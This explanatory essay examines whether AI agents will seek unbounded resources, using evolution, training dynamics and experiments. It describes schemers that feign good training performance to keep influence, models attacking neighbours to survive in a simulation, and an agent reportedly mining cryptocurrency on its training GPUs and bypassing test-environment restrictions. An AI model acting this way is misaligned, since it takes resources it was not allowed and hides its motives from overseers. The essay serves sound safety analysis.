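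Competition need not make a technology more dangerous. Boudry and Friederich observe that flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, partly because regulators set standards and a crash could ruin an airline's reputation. They acknowledge that AI has many more uses than aircraft and is harder to understand. They also warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since people have bred fighting dogs and an army could select AI systems for killing.

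An intelligent system might work out what its developers want and hide its real motives. Boudry and Friederich reply that it would do so only if it already had motives worth hiding, so such deception can't explain how selfishness arises. That is a fair answer to the evolutionary argument, but it leaves open whether training could produce such motives in another way.

### Getting more than one selects for

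An experiment shows how a market can change a population of agents in a way nobody intended. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had 20 agents answer an arithmetic question in each of 25 rounds. All the agents ran on the same language model and differed only in their standing instructions. Each answer earned 100 units of currency. In one market a wrong answer cost 500 units, and in another each token (a word or piece of a word) cost one unit. The researchers replaced bankrupt agents with new ones whose instructions were altered copies of the most profitable agents' instructions. For comparison, they ran a version without payments in which they replaced agents at random. They repeated each version ten times.

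| Version | Correct answers, first and last rounds | Tokens per question, first and last rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 |
| No payments | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 |

The agents did not know the payment rules, received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not have been trying to stay in business. The second market did not reward wrong answers, but accuracy collapsed because agents that wrote less also worked through less of each problem. Similarly, when Muir bred hens from the best layer in each cage, he also produced more aggressive birds.

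Real customers would soon notice an agent that got nine sums in ten wrong, but they might miss a subtler fault that came with a trait they liked. Selection by people therefore doesn't ensure that customers get only the traits they want.

### Whether people can keep control of the breeding

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. They worry more than Boudry and Friederich that a breeder scenario could turn into an ecosystem one. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, describes their main objection to the comparison with domestication. Breeders have mostly selected animals and plants for traits that don't make them harder to control, such as fur colour or the taste of milk, whereas developers select AI systems for intelligence,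 which might make them harder to control.

Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. The example is not very reassuring, because a chess program can only play chess. An agent that can write software and spend money has many more ways to cause trouble if it has a motive to.

Müller and colleagues add in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that developers can judge complex systems only by their behavior, so they may miss rare failures. If a system fails disastrously in one task in a million, a developer who tests it on 100,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing no such failure. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that people bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. That is true, but a single vicious dog can do only limited harm.

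Both sides agree that AI systems copying themselves without supervision would be dangerous. Attempts to destroy them would favour the copies best at surviving, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, rather than a catastrophe, but supports a ban on releasing such agents.

### What training rewards

Training shapes artificial systems before any selection between finished ones takes place. The engineer Drexler (2026) argues in *The Resource Frame* that training gives them no basic drive to survive. Every living rabbit descends from ancestors that all survived long enough to breed. A neural network learns through repeated small changes to its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Each change is meant to improve its score on a task, and even a failed attempt provides information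 about what to change. The score doesn't depend on whether the system continues to exist.

Drexler therefore expects systems that apply their intelligence when asked, without wanting resources for themselves. They may still act as if they want to survive, because they learn from text written by people who do. He thinks developers can change this imitated behaviour more easily than they could change a drive that everything else depended on.

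Drexler accepts that some training can produce agents that pursue goals. In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries out actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward. He notes that a system trained this way to win a game has not been trained to want to play often. He claims that developers can build highly capable systems that people can still steer, not that all systems will be steerable. Even if he is right, competition may lead some developers to build systems that people cannot steer.

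Drexler's argument seems strongest for short tasks. In a long task, an agent that keeps itself running is more likely to finish. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of an interruption that ends the task, such as running out of computing time, and that an agent can reduce this to 0.1% by securing some extra computing time in advance.

| Steps in the task | Chance of finishing without extra computing time | Chance of finishing with it |
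|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

Training that rewards only finished tasks would strengthen the habit of securing computing time, especially when the tasks are long, even if developers didn't include survival in the score. But the habit might be harmless, and the reward gives the agent no reason to keep going after the task is done.

### Different motives, same reward

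Training could also produce a wider motive. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a post on the Alignment Forum, treats a motive as a pattern inside the system that gains influence when the behaviour it causes earns reward. It describes three kinds of motive that could do equally well in training:

- A *fitness-seeker* wants reward, or something closely connected with it.
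- A *schemer* has a long-term goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and performs well in training so that it will still have influence afterwards.
- A *mixture* combines narrower motives that each lead to good results on some of the tasks.

Agents with these different motives can earn the same reward during training, much as animals A and B both stop at ten nuts, but behave differently afterwards. A schemer has a reason to gain lasting power because power helps with almost any long-term goal. In a comment on the post, its author suggests that a fitness-seeker's unwanted preferences probably take less to satisfy and extend less far into the future. The post does not establish how often training would produce each kind of agent.

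Motives may also change after training. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that a system with modest aims could develop longer-term ones during use, for example because copies of it influence one another. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* compares this to human culture, which explains many motives that natural selection doesn't. A developer who finds that a new system has limited motives therefore can't assume they will stay limited.

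### Language models in a world with food and death

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put agents in a simulated world based on Sugarscape, a 1990s model of creatures competing for food. Each of eight language models in turn controlled the agents, which lived on a 30-by-30 grid. An agent used two units of energy to move, one to stay put and 150 to produce offspring. Each food source provided 50 units, and an agent that ran out of energy died. Agents could also share energy, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The instructions explained these rules but gave the agents no goal.

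When food was plentiful and agents could not attack one another, those running GPT-4o-mini multiplied exponentially for 200 steps. Running the models became so expensive that the researchers used only GPT-4o-mini for this experiment, and they later capped the population at 60. In the capped version, agents running GPT-4.1-mini settled down once they had plenty of energy, while those running GPT-4o kept exploring. The settled agents may have had all they wanted, but they also had less use for more energy because they could no longer reproduce.

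In another experiment, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. The researchers ran it with the usual instructions and again with an added sentence saying the agent was a player in a simulation game.

| Model | Attacked, usual instructions | Attacked, told it was a game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
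| The other five | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests only about six trials for each model and set of instructions. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that the models learned something like a survival instinct from human writing, and that larger models are more aggressive. But GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which they count among the larger models, never attacked. One sentence was enough to largely suppress the instinct in GPT-4o, so it looks more like the imitation that Drexler describes than a basic drive.

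The researchers also told agents to fetch treasure. Seven of the eight models always went for it when the way was safe. When lethal poison lay in the way, four models went for it in only a third of trials, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still went every time. The agents that turned back may have wanted to survive, or may have expected to die before they reached the treasure. All these models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

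### Resource-seeking during training

In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning makes a language model more inclined to seek survival and power. They gave the same 76 tasks to 16 released versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, each from a different stage of its training. The tasks covered topics such as a model avoiding shutdown or running copies of itself. A second model judged whether each answer showed the reasoning that instrumental convergence predicts.

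| Stage of training | Answers showing such reasoning |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25% |
| After learning which answers people prefer | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 12% |

So more reinforcement learning did not steadily increase this reasoning. A larger version of the model also showed less of it at the end (22%) than after the first stage (36%). The peak is uncertain, because when the researchers had another model judge the answers from step 200, the two judges agreed on only 55% of them. The training rewarded correct answers to problems that a computer can check, such as those in mathematics, so we can infer little from it about training on long projects, where keeping a supply of resources should matter more.

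An agent called ROME actually took resources. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that researchers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba found it trying to mine cryptocurrency during training, though nobody had told it to. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining* quotes the researchers' explanation that the agent had diverted processors from its own training as an "instrumental side effect" of reinforcement learning. In this and other incidents, agents have also bypassed restrictions on their test environments.

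This case shows that an agent can take resources without permission even when nobody has asked it to gather any, but not how much would have been enough for the agent or whether it had any use for the money. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* stresses that the mining was not a conscious decision. Whether the agent's motive was bounded depends less on that than on whether it would have stopped while mining was still easy.

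### One agent or many copies

AI systems can use more and more resources even if none of them wants more. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of an assistant, each of which uses one kilowatt of electricity and has no use for more. If demand doubles the number of copies every six months, after five years there will be about ten million, using about ten gigawatts. As with the squirrels at Kluane, total consumption will have grown mainly because there are more individuals.

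A shortage of chips, electricity or customers would slow this growth, but satisfying each copy's preferences would not. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) notes that, at least at first, people will decide which systems receive computing power and so which lineages grow. But a single company may not be able to stop the growth if its competitors keep adding copies.

A single agent might also rent far more computing power for its own purposes without copying itself. If an agent copies itself because the copies help it reach a goal, its motive drives the growth of the population too. Heylighen warns against giving agents the ability to replicate because copies that varied would then be selected for how well they spread. Copies could become more common this way even if they had no wish to multiply.

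### What each kind of limit predicts

An explanation of why animals stop expanding predicts what machines will do only if the same kind of limit applies to them. Training might produce either satiable or insatiable motives, so a mouse's satiable hunger is not in itself a reason to expect a satiable machine. The table assumes that each explanation carries over to machines. An observation that counts against a prediction may therefore mean that machines differ from animals rather than that the explanation of animals was wrong.

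| What stops animals | What to expect as AI becomes more capable | What would count against this | Safeguard it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded capability | Each agent takes more as resources become easier and safer to get | Agents that understand how more would help them leave it untaken, even when it is easy and safe to get | Strict limits on access to money, computing power and permissions, with close monitoring |
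| Bounded motive | Each agent stops at about the same amount, however easy it is to get more | An agent with the same goal keeps taking more as the effort or risk falls | Training for goals that a modest amount satisfies, and repeated checks that they stay that way |
| Both | Agents take more of some things as obstacles fall, but reach a point where they want no more of others | Lowering the effort and risk never changes what agents take, or always leads them to take more of everything | Limits on access, especially to things of which agents never seem to have enough, combined with training for modest goals |
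| A limit on the population alone | Total use rises with the number of copies, while each copy uses about the same amount | Total use keeps rising when the number of copies and their workload stay fixed | Limits on how many copies people run, and a ban on agents that copy themselves without supervision |

If capability is the limit, an agent's power-seeking may increase suddenly, since Tarsney links power-seeking to a chance of almost absolute power. The agent might take little while people could easily stop it and much more once they could not, so modest behaviour in a weak system would be poor evidence of how a stronger one would behave.

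Even an agent with a satiable goal may take more after its planning improves, because it may discover new uses for resources, as the nut gatherer did once it could anticipate winter. Researchers would then have to check whether its use of resources levels off again. They would also have to check that the agent knew more resources were available, and that it wasn't leaving them alone only because it had recognised the situation as a test.

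To apply the safeguard for populations, regulators would need to know when a group of systems has begun to evolve. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose an "evolvability risk assessment" for this purpose. It would examine the whole system a model runs in, because a model that seems harmless on its own could be part of a system that copies it, varies the copies and keeps those that spread best.
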